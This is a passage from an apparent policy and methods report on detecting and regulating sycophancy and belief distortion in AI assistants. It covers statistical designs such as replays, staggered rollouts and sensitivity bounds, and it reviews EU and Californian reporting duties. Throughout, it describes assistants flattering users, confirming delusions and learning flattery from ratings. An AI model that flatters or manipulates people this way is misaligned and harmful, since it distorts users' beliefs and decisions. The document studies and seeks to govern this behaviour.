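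The people who rate chats may also have changed. As models improve, fewer users press thumbs-down over code that does not run, so conversations about personal matters make up a larger share of the ratings. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Even if disempowerment potential occurred only in thumbs-up chats, and in a constant fraction of them, this shift would have raised the overall rate by only about 15% (83.7/72.8), which seems too little to explain a sharp increase. But the kinds of people who give a thumbs-up, and the kinds of chats that get one, may have changed as well, and the calculation does not limit how much that could have contributed.

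The researchers sampled about the same number of interactions from each month, so their data does not show whether ratings became more or less common. A surge in ratings around June would make it more plausible that the mix of people giving ratings had changed.

Several of these causes could reinforce each other. A model that is better at discussing feelings attracts people who want to discuss them, and those people rate it more often and tell it more. Sharma and colleagues think several causes probably contributed to the rise and do not attribute it to any one. The evidence supports the claim that something besides the mix of broad subjects changed, but it cannot show how much of the change was in Claude and how much was in the people rating it.

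### What a new release can reveal

The simplest way to judge a release is to compare users before and after it. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, linked 210,840 Google Play reviews of the companion app Character.AI to the version available when each review appeared. They looked for versions where ratings rose or fell by more than 0.3. As with the Reddit posts about GPT‑5, a shift that large can come from a change in who writes reviews. If 1,000 reviewers give an average of 4 stars, another 120 one-star reviews would lower the average to about 3.7.

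A model's behaviour can also change between releases. For the typical kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked at OpenAI, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. An analyst who compares the week before a release with the week after could therefore mistake ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new model.

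A randomised release is the best remedy, and Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials in their conclusion. The company must compare everyone it assigned to each version, including people who quit. Comparing only users who disclosed distress can bring the bias back, because the warmer version may have encouraged more people to disclose it. The company also has to measure sycophancy itself, which OpenAI's live test of GPT‑4o did not do when it measured approval and use.

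Comparing randomly assigned versions also requires that one user's version not affect another user. This condition can fail when both partners in a quarrel consult the same assistant. If one gets the flattering version and refuses to apologise, the partner with the frank version may fare worse as a result.

Many companies dislike keeping some customers on an old model, which *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) attributes to operational problems and the wish for a consistent product. It also notes that a worldwide launch leaves no comparison group and usually coincides with advertising and press coverage. The paper proposes comparing people who use the same version for different tasks, since a new version may improve coding much more than writing. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered 81–88% of the true effect, and all of it after correction for measurement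 error. It assumes that users don't choose their tasks in response to the model's quality. That may hold for an accountant, but it is doubtful when studying flattery, since people may take their marriage troubles to an assistant because it agrees with them.

A staggered rollout, in which some regions get a version before others, is a good compromise. Suppose Region A gets a less flattering version first, while Region B keeps the old one. The share of surveyed users who report having recently fallen out with someone then drops from 10% to 8% in Region A and from 9% to 8.5% in Region B. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the regions to start at different levels. It assumes that Region A would also have improved by half a percentage point without the new version.

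*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this method when Change.org introduced an AI writing tool region by region. Analysts usually check the assumption by seeing whether the regions moved together before the rollout, but early access can make this check unreliable. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) studied how Google's AI Overviews affected Reddit, starting from the international launch on 15 August 2024. American users, a large part of Reddit's audience, had had the feature since 14 May, so the "before" period included two and a half months of partial exposure. The estimated increase in daily comments was 12.0% with the August date and 10.1% with the May date. An AI company that gives volunteers early access to a new model would face the same problem.

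### Replaying chats and following the same users

When a company cannot delay a release, it can replay the same conversations on several models. This keeps the topics and users' messages identical, so any difference in the replies comes from the models or from imperfections in the replay.

Anthropic could use replays to investigate the trend in Claude's rated chats, if it still has the older models. It would take chats from late 2024 and late 2025, run both sets on a model from each period, and grade the replies. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

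| Share of replies with disempowerment potential | Chats from late 2024 | Chats from late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model from 2024 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Model from 2025 | 2.3% | 5.0% |

Changing the model raises the rate by about 15% in either column, while changing the chats more than doubles it in either row. The main cause may therefore be the users or the raters, but the later chats also contain earlier replies from the 2025 model, which may have encouraged users to say more extreme things. Replaying only the reply to each user's first message would remove that influence, though it would miss flattery that builds up during a conversation.

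OpenAI's results suggest that replays work best for detecting large differences. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replays by Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Overall, though, the replay predictions for GPT‑5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change. OpenAI also says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

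Outsiders can run replays too. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 chats from the public WildChat collection on each of three models. In about 64% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, where guessing would give 50%. That accuracy is useful for a first look but too low to rank two assistants with confidence.

A replay cannot show how the user would have responded, and a language model playing the user does not reliably show it either. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) warns that the simulated user can change along with the treatment. If people who seek out flattering assistants tend to be lonely, a language model may have learned that association and play a lonelier person when the assistant is flattering. The experiment would then compare two different people, even though the researcher assigned the assistant at random.

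Researchers can also follow the same real users as the model changes. This controls for lasting differences between people, such as a tendency to seek reassurance. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) did this with the most active 1% of WildChat users, to see whether updates to OpenAI's GPT models made the ideas in their chats less varied. The analysis accounted for each user's identity, the date, the language and how long the person had been active. All six versions pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. Heavy users may also respond differently from occasional ones.

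Following the same user over time does not control for circumstances that change at the same time as the model. If someone moves to a new version in the week her marriage ends, her messages will change whether or not the new version is more flattering. Across many users, such events should mostly cancel out when the company chooses the date of the change, but not when users switch because of what is happening in their lives.

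### Adjusting data that nobody randomised

Reweighting tries to correct data in which some conversations are underrepresented. If relationship chats make up 40% of use but only 10% of ratings, the analyst can give each of their ratings four times as much weight. The corrected approval rate is

Q = Σ π_c · q_c,

where π_c is topic c's share of all chats and q_c is the share of its ratings that are positive. This works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to rate a chat.

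The ratings alone can't show whether that condition holds. Suppose 1,000 relationship chats receive 30 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. This could happen if half of the users are satisfied and 6% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users give a rating. It could also happen if 75% are satisfied, but only 4% of satisfied users give a rating, compared with 12% of dissatisfied users.

Morandi and Viswanathan simulated biased feedback on a public dataset, with GPT-4 scores standing in for the truth. The raw feedback was off by 25–43 percentage points. Their statistical models were still off by 22–33 points without outside information about who responds, and by 4–13 points with it. They say operators can get this information from the feedback channel itself. That seems optimistic, since the same feedback counts could come from very different response rates. Asking a random sample of the users who did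 not rate would be more reliable.

Analysts can detect some hidden bias with a negative control, an outcome that flattery could not have caused. Suppose heavily flattered users are 1.5 times as likely as others to lose a friend, and also 1.5 times as likely to have lost a job before they first used the assistant. The assistant cannot have caused the earlier job losses, so the two groups probably differed from the start.

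A similar check could help with the Claude trend. The share of people who have recently lost a parent should not double in a year. If the share of rated chats that mention such a loss did double, either users had become more open or different people were rating chats. If that share stayed level, greater openness would be a less likely explanation for the trend, though users might have become more open about their marriages but not about bereavement.

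A sensitivity bound shows how strong a hidden bias would have to be to account for a result. In the example of the 10,000 users, those who were heavily flattered were RR = 1.9 times as likely to fall out with someone. To explain this entirely, a hidden factor would need to be linked to both flattery and falling out by a ratio of at least

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.9 + √(1.9 × 0.9) ≈ 3.2,

or by a larger ratio for one if the other is smaller. Epidemiologists call this number the E-value. Personal crisis is strong enough in the example, because it is about 4.5 times as common among heavily flattered users and makes falling out six times as likely. An analyst who had no data on crises would have to judge whether such a strong factor was plausible, and for people seeking personal advice it often is.

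The same reasoning applies to changes in who rates chats. If the share of chats with disempowerment potential rose from 2% to 5% among rated chats but stayed the same among all chats, the rate at which users rate such chats, relative to other chats, would have to rise by a factor of about 2.6. Anthropic could check this for recent months by comparing how often users rate the two kinds of chat in ordinary traffic.

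### Testing a version suspected of harm

The most convincing study design can be the hardest to justify, because to measure the harm from a flattering version, a company has to leave some people on it while others get something better. Without a comparison, the company might leave everyone on the harmful version or replace it with one that is no better.

An experiment that gives some users more flattery than the public version does is hard to defend in ordinary use, because it could lead to harm, such as a divorce, that can't be undone when the study ends. Giving some users less flattery is much easier to justify, although those who are attached to a warm assistant may be distressed when it becomes cooler, as some were when OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o. If a company can't upgrade everyone at once, choosing the order at random adds little risk, since some people would have to wait anyway.

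Medical researchers generally consider random assignment acceptable while experts are unsure which treatment is better. By that standard, a company could test whether a slightly franker assistant improves users' relationships, because franker advice might help some people and discourage others from seeking help. If the company had good evidence that a version was confirming users' delusions, it should withdraw that version without waiting for a more precise estimate. It should also decide in advance what level of harm would end a trial early, and have someone outside the product team monitor the results.

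Asking for consent could make the study underestimate the effect on ordinary users, because people who know that an assistant may be flattering them might discount its praise. The company could tell volunteers that the versions differ in how readily they agree, but wait until afterwards to reveal which one each person had. Volunteers will still differ from other users, and people in the middle of a delusion may be unable to give meaningful consent. Replays are better for them, because researchers can grade the dangerous replies without showing them to anyone.

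Companies already run A/B tests to find out which version users prefer, often without asking each participant for consent. Requiring special consent only for tests that measure harm would give companies a reason not to measure it. It would be fairer to apply the same protections to any test in which one version is likely to be more flattering, whether the company is measuring harm or daily use.

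## Legal duties to report harm and rights of access to data

A company that tests its assistant or monitors its traffic may find harm that nobody outside can see. The law seldom requires it to tell the public, and a duty to tell a regulator usually depends on details such as whether someone died or whether the users were children. Four kinds of duty are easy to confuse:

- Incident reporting means telling an authority about a particular event, such as a user's death.
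- Aggregate reporting means filing or publishing totals, such as how often an assistant referred someone to a crisis line.
- Systemic risk assessment means examining what a service could do to the population as a whole, and reducing the dangers.
- Data access means letting outside researchers study the company's data for themselves.

### A doubling with no known victim

Suppose a provider's own analysis shows severe belief distortion rising from 0.05% to 0.10% of conversations over two months. Anthropic's published rate of severe reality distortion potential for Claude, 0.076%, is between these. Nobody has complained, and the analysis hides users' identities, so the provider doesn't know of anyone who came to harm. If it sampled 100,000 conversations each time, the count rose from 50 to 100, an increase of about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. On a service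 with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 50,000 more such conversations daily.

| Rule | Must the provider tell anyone about the doubling? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, incident reports | No, because a rate is not an incident |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk duties | Possibly the EU's AI Office, if the rise undermines an earlier risk assessment |
| EU Digital Services Act | Probably, but so far only for ChatGPT, and only in a yearly assessment |
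| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | No |
| California's Adam's Law on children and companion chatbots | Not directly, though an audit might mention it if children are affected |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act on catastrophic risks | No |
| Federal Trade Commission information orders | Only if an order asks for it |

### Incidents and systemic risks under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73*. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone died, and two for a widespread infringement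 or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

A general assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 would seldom apply to it. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The most capable general-purpose models come under Article 55 instead, which has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. It requires their providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the reporting duty for high-risk systems but expressly excludes the Article 55 duty.

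Both duties depend on what counts as a serious incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) gives the definition as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a psychiatrist wrote to OpenAI that ChatGPT had worsened a patient's psychosis, the company would have a possible incident to investigate, but it could not assess any individual patient's condition from a rate of 0.10%.

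The definition is hard to apply even when there is a patient. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* expresses doubt that companies will judge the threshold consistently, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of its terms are vague or undefined. The word "indirectly" could matter a great deal for assistants, because the harm usually comes from something the user does after the conversation.

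Article 55 also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, a duty that applies much better to the doubling. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable effects on public health or society as a whole that can spread at scale, so it does not require an identified victim. But this duty does not require providers to announce every change in a risk.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a provider can rely on it to show compliance with Article 55. Every company that signs the code's safety chapter must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Signatories must also give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, and update it if they have reason to think their grounds for calling those risks acceptable no longer hold.

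The doubling could trigger such an update, but a provider could argue that it doesn't show harmful manipulation, which the code describes as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. An assistant that has drifted into agreeing with delusions may affect a large population without any strategy. The provider would still have to consider whether the rise amounts to a different systemic risk, such as one to public health, but it would make that judgement itself, using its own threshold.

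Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This distortion of behaviour can be the system's objective or just its effect. A provider could still argue that flattery learned from ratings is not purposeful and so falls outside the ban, though *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests that a court could impute a purpose to the system.

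A second ban in the same article covers exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It could apply to a model that had learned to encourage delusions in people with a psychotic illness. A provider that suspects it has broken either ban must stop, but neither ban requires it to report the problem.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

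The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT has 159 million, according to TechCentral.ie's *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 and that it must comply by January 2027. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms the same day, but it did not designate Claude.

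Designating a chatbot as a search engine was contested. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), published six months before the designation, argued that a service that composes answers instead of listing links fits the DSA's definition of a search engine, because the law should look at what the service does for its users. The Commission describes ChatGPT as a hybrid that can answer questions itself or search the internet first. OpenAI might therefore argue that the search engine rules do not cover conversations in which ChatGPT never searches, such as one where a user asks whether her sister was wrong.

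If the rules do cover it, the doubling belongs in OpenAI's risk assessment. Article 34 of the DSA requires designated services to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the services to take measures to reduce them. Independent auditors check compliance every year.

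This is the clearest duty in the example, but it works slowly. If the doubling appeared in February 2027, a month after the first assessment, the Commission might not read about it until early 2028. The public would probably wait longer, because companies publish their assessments only after the audit. They may also remove confidential information before publishing. The first services the Commission designated, in April 2023, published their first assessments in November 2024. At the same pace, ChatGPT's first assessment would appear in about March 2028.

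Researchers could learn of the rise sooner through Article 40, which gives vetted researchers a right to non-public data if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. They apply to the national regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which for OpenAI is Ireland. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The regulator then sends the request to the company, which has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger its security or its trade secrets.

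A sensible request about the doubling would cover the weekly rates, the classifier's instructions, the dates when the classifier or the model changed, and the results of any human checks. None of this requires the conversations themselves, so privacy would be a weak reason to refuse. The main obstacle is knowing what to ask for. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 require companies to publish an overview of the data they hold, with examples, but the examples might not include an internal measure of belief distortion.

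Article 40 also gives researchers easier access to data that is already public on a service. That is valuable on Reddit, where anyone can read the posts, but of little use for ChatGPT, where nearly every conversation is private.

### California's annual count of crisis referrals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an early law regulating companion chatbots, defines them as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. ChatGPT and Claude do all of these tasks, but people also confide in them, so they could fall within the definition even though they aren't sold as companions.

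SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the annual reports it requires start on 1 July 2027. Each operator must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times it referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must also describe its protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing its chatbot from encouraging them. The office posts data from the reports online.

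The report "shall include only" these items, so an operator that wanted to disclose the doubling could not do so there. The law also requires operators to measure suicidal ideation using evidence-based methods, but the report does not include the resulting rate. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version that would have required operators to report how often users or chatbots raised suicidal ideation and to undergo regular outside audits.

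The final report also serves its stated purpose poorly. A press release from the California Senate said annual reporting would cover the connection between chatbot use and suicidal ideation. Suppose an operator made 100,000 referrals in one year and 150,000 in the next. More users may have been in distress, the service may have grown by half, or better software may have recognised 90% of the same cases instead of 60%. The reports include neither the number of users nor the share of cases the software detects, so the state could not tell these explanations apart, and an operator would look worse after improving its detection.

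### The rule against flattering children

In September 2026 California passed SB 1119, a law that explicitly mentions flattery. Known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, it covers companion chatbots that allow users under 18. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Operators must also try to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, suggesting the child needs to return often, or claiming a special understanding of the child.

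This list comes closer to covering user-pleasing manipulation than anything in the EU's laws. It covers flattery even if nobody intended it, and it does not require proof that the child was harmed. The law also requires the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, with some exceptions from the age of 16, which removes one way an assistant could tailor its flattery to a particular child. Most of these rules apply from 1 July 2027, according to The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026).

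The duties to disclose are much weaker than the duties to protect. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must document a risk assessment that includes the results of its own evaluations of covered harms, such as severe psychological harm. It does not have to file this assessment with the state, and it only has to publish a general description of its safety measures.

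The operator must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that is later, and then every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audit rules until 2032. The operator must send a summary of the audit to California's Attorney General within 30 business days and post a shorter one on its website within 90 days. The Attorney General can demand the full report "for cause" but must keep it confidential.

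Suppose the doubling in the example occurs among children and no release caused it. No new risk assessment would be due, because only a new or substantially modified chatbot requires one. The next auditor might see the figures when checking how well the safeguards work, but the next audit could be two years away. The Attorney General would first need a reason to ask for the full report, and the company holds the figures that would provide one.

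The law creates two channels for complaints, but both rely on someone noticing the harm. People must be able to report an incident directly to the operator, and the Attorney General must open a public complaints system by 1 January 2028.

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let qualified researchers study anonymised, aggregated audit data and would have had the Attorney General publish an annual report on trends. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) had warned that such a report would bring major yearly costs for the Attorney General. The enacted law contains neither provision, although GovBuddy's summary of the bill still says to expect an annual public report from 2028.

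### Catastrophes and federal inquiries

SB 53, another Californian law, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). These incidents include theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to events that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

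The belief distortion example falls well outside these definitions. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes control. If an assistant contributed to 60 separate suicides over a year, they would not qualify because they would not be a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on catastrophic harm. It gives developers a shorter deadline of 72 hours to report an incident, but the belief distortion trend would still not count as an incident.

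The Federal Trade Commission can demand data that no law requires companies to report. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information without first alleging that a company broke the law. Such an order could compel a company to reveal a rate of belief distortion among teenagers, but it does not require the company to report later changes.

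These inquiries can also take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029. Australia's online safety regulator has a comparable power, and in October 2025 it required four companion chatbot companies to explain how they protect children.

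### What privacy law lets a company use and keep

Publishing overall trends rarely creates a privacy problem, though some companies may cite privacy as a reason not to disclose them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to truly anonymous statistics, and a figure such as "0.10% of 100,000 conversations" identifies nobody. Producing the figure does involve personal data, because software has to read what people wrote.

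Much of that data is sensitive. The GDPR gives special protection to information about health, religion, sex life and political opinions, and the EU's highest court has held that this includes information a company can infer. A label such as "possible delusion" on a user's account may therefore be health data even if the user never mentioned an illness. The company would then need a specific legal ground to process it, such as explicit consent or, under certain conditions, scientific research.

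The GDPR also limits how a company can reuse data. Someone who asks an assistant about her marriage shares the details to get an answer, and using them to sell her a divorce lawyer's services would serve a different purpose. The regulation is more permissive about reuse for research and statistics, with safeguards. A weekly rate is easier to justify under these rules than a system that tracks each user for a month to look for regret, because the rate doesn't require a record of any individual.

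Adam's Law applies a similar limit to children's personal information. Operators may use or share it only as necessary to provide the service, protect safety and security, or comply with the law and defend legal claims. Checking children's chats for flattery should qualify as protecting safety. Giving identifiable chats to a university is harder to justify because the list does not mention outside research.

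Rules on retention and deletion make it harder to measure how much a problem has grown. A company that sees its rate of flagged conversations double will want to rerun the same classifier on the older conversations, but many of them may no longer exist. Suppose the classifier originally flagged 50 of 100,000 conversations, or 0.05%, and the rate has since risen to 0.10%. If embarrassed users have deleted 30% of the flagged conversations and other users have deleted 10% of the rest, the rerun would flag 35 of about 90,000, or 0.039%. The rate would then appear to have risen by a factor of 2.6 instead of two.

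The company can save the anonymous weekly counts with the version of the classifier that produced them, and run the old and new classifiers side by side for a few weeks whenever it changes classifiers. Neither step requires it to keep a conversation that a user has deleted. Keeping everything forever would also solve this problem, but the downsides would be unacceptable.

Laws that require companies to keep conversations cover the most extreme ones. Adam's Law requires an operator to preserve the relevant records for at least three years if it has warned a parent about an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or if it knows that a child died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. These records are useful evidence for a court, but they cannot show whether the chatbot's behaviour was getting worse, because that requires a comparison with ordinary conversations.

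### The dispute over mandatory trend reports

EU law already requires trend reports for medical devices. Under Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not individually serious if it could significantly affect the balance between a device's benefits and risks. They must specify the expected rate and the statistical method in advance. If the belief distortion occurred in an app regulated as a treatment for depression, the doubling might require a report, although the same rise in a general assistant with far more users does not.

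The best argument for extending this duty to assistants is that a company can be nearly certain that someone has come to harm without knowing who. Suppose one in 10,000 of the 50,000 extra conversations each day contributes to a hospital stay. That would be five people a day on average, with less than a 1% chance of a day with none. Under a rule that requires an identified patient, these cases would not count as incidents until a patient or relative linked a hospital stay to the assistant and contacted the company.

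Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning for authorities first among the purposes of the EU's incident reports, followed by accountability and timely correction. Reporting trends would give better early warning than reporting incidents, since a trend can appear before the worst cases. Without a duty to report trends, access to this data depends on companies' goodwill. Anthropic chose to publish its rates for Claude and could stop. OpenAI's internal figures on life advice became public only because an employee gave them to a newspaper.

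False alarms are a serious objection to a duty to report. Suppose a company checks 20 measures of harm every week, or 1,040 comparisons a year. If it had to report every rise that had a 5% probability of occurring by chance, it would send about 52 false reports a year. Requiring a rise of four standard errors would cut this to about one in 30 years. But no statistical threshold can rule out a faulty classifier. If the measured rate of harm were one in 2,000 conversations, an updated classifier that wrongly flagged one more in every 2,000 would double it, even if actual harm hadn't changed.

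A reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for harm. A company that never measures belief distortion would never have to report that its rate had doubled, and its lawyers may prefer not to measure it because a report could become evidence in a lawsuit. A company that applied a stricter standard would also report higher rates than a less careful competitor, and some companies might adjust their classifiers to lower their reported rates. These problems are good reasons to reject a rule that applies only to companies that already have the data, but requiring every large provider to measure the same few harms would avoid most of them.

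A headline announcing that delusions had doubled on ChatGPT would frighten people even if the classifier was wrong. Confidential notices to a regulator would avoid this, but the public could not tell whether the regulator acted on them. Publishing the rates once a year, after checks, would be a reasonable compromise, though regulators would need money and staff to do it.

The best version of the duty would follow the medical device rule. Each large provider would register its measure, normal rate and threshold before it saw the results. If the rate crossed the threshold, the provider would have perhaps 30 days to rerun the analysis with the same classifier and a constant mix of topics, and to have reviewers read flagged conversations from users who had consented. If the rise remained after these checks, the provider would notify the regulator, even if it had found no victim.

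Such a duty should not delay a fix. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence, but in a case like the April 2025 ChatGPT update, it might have delayed an experiment with the live system prompt until the company had notified the regulator. A trend rule could let the company change the model at once if it kept a copy of the old version for replays.
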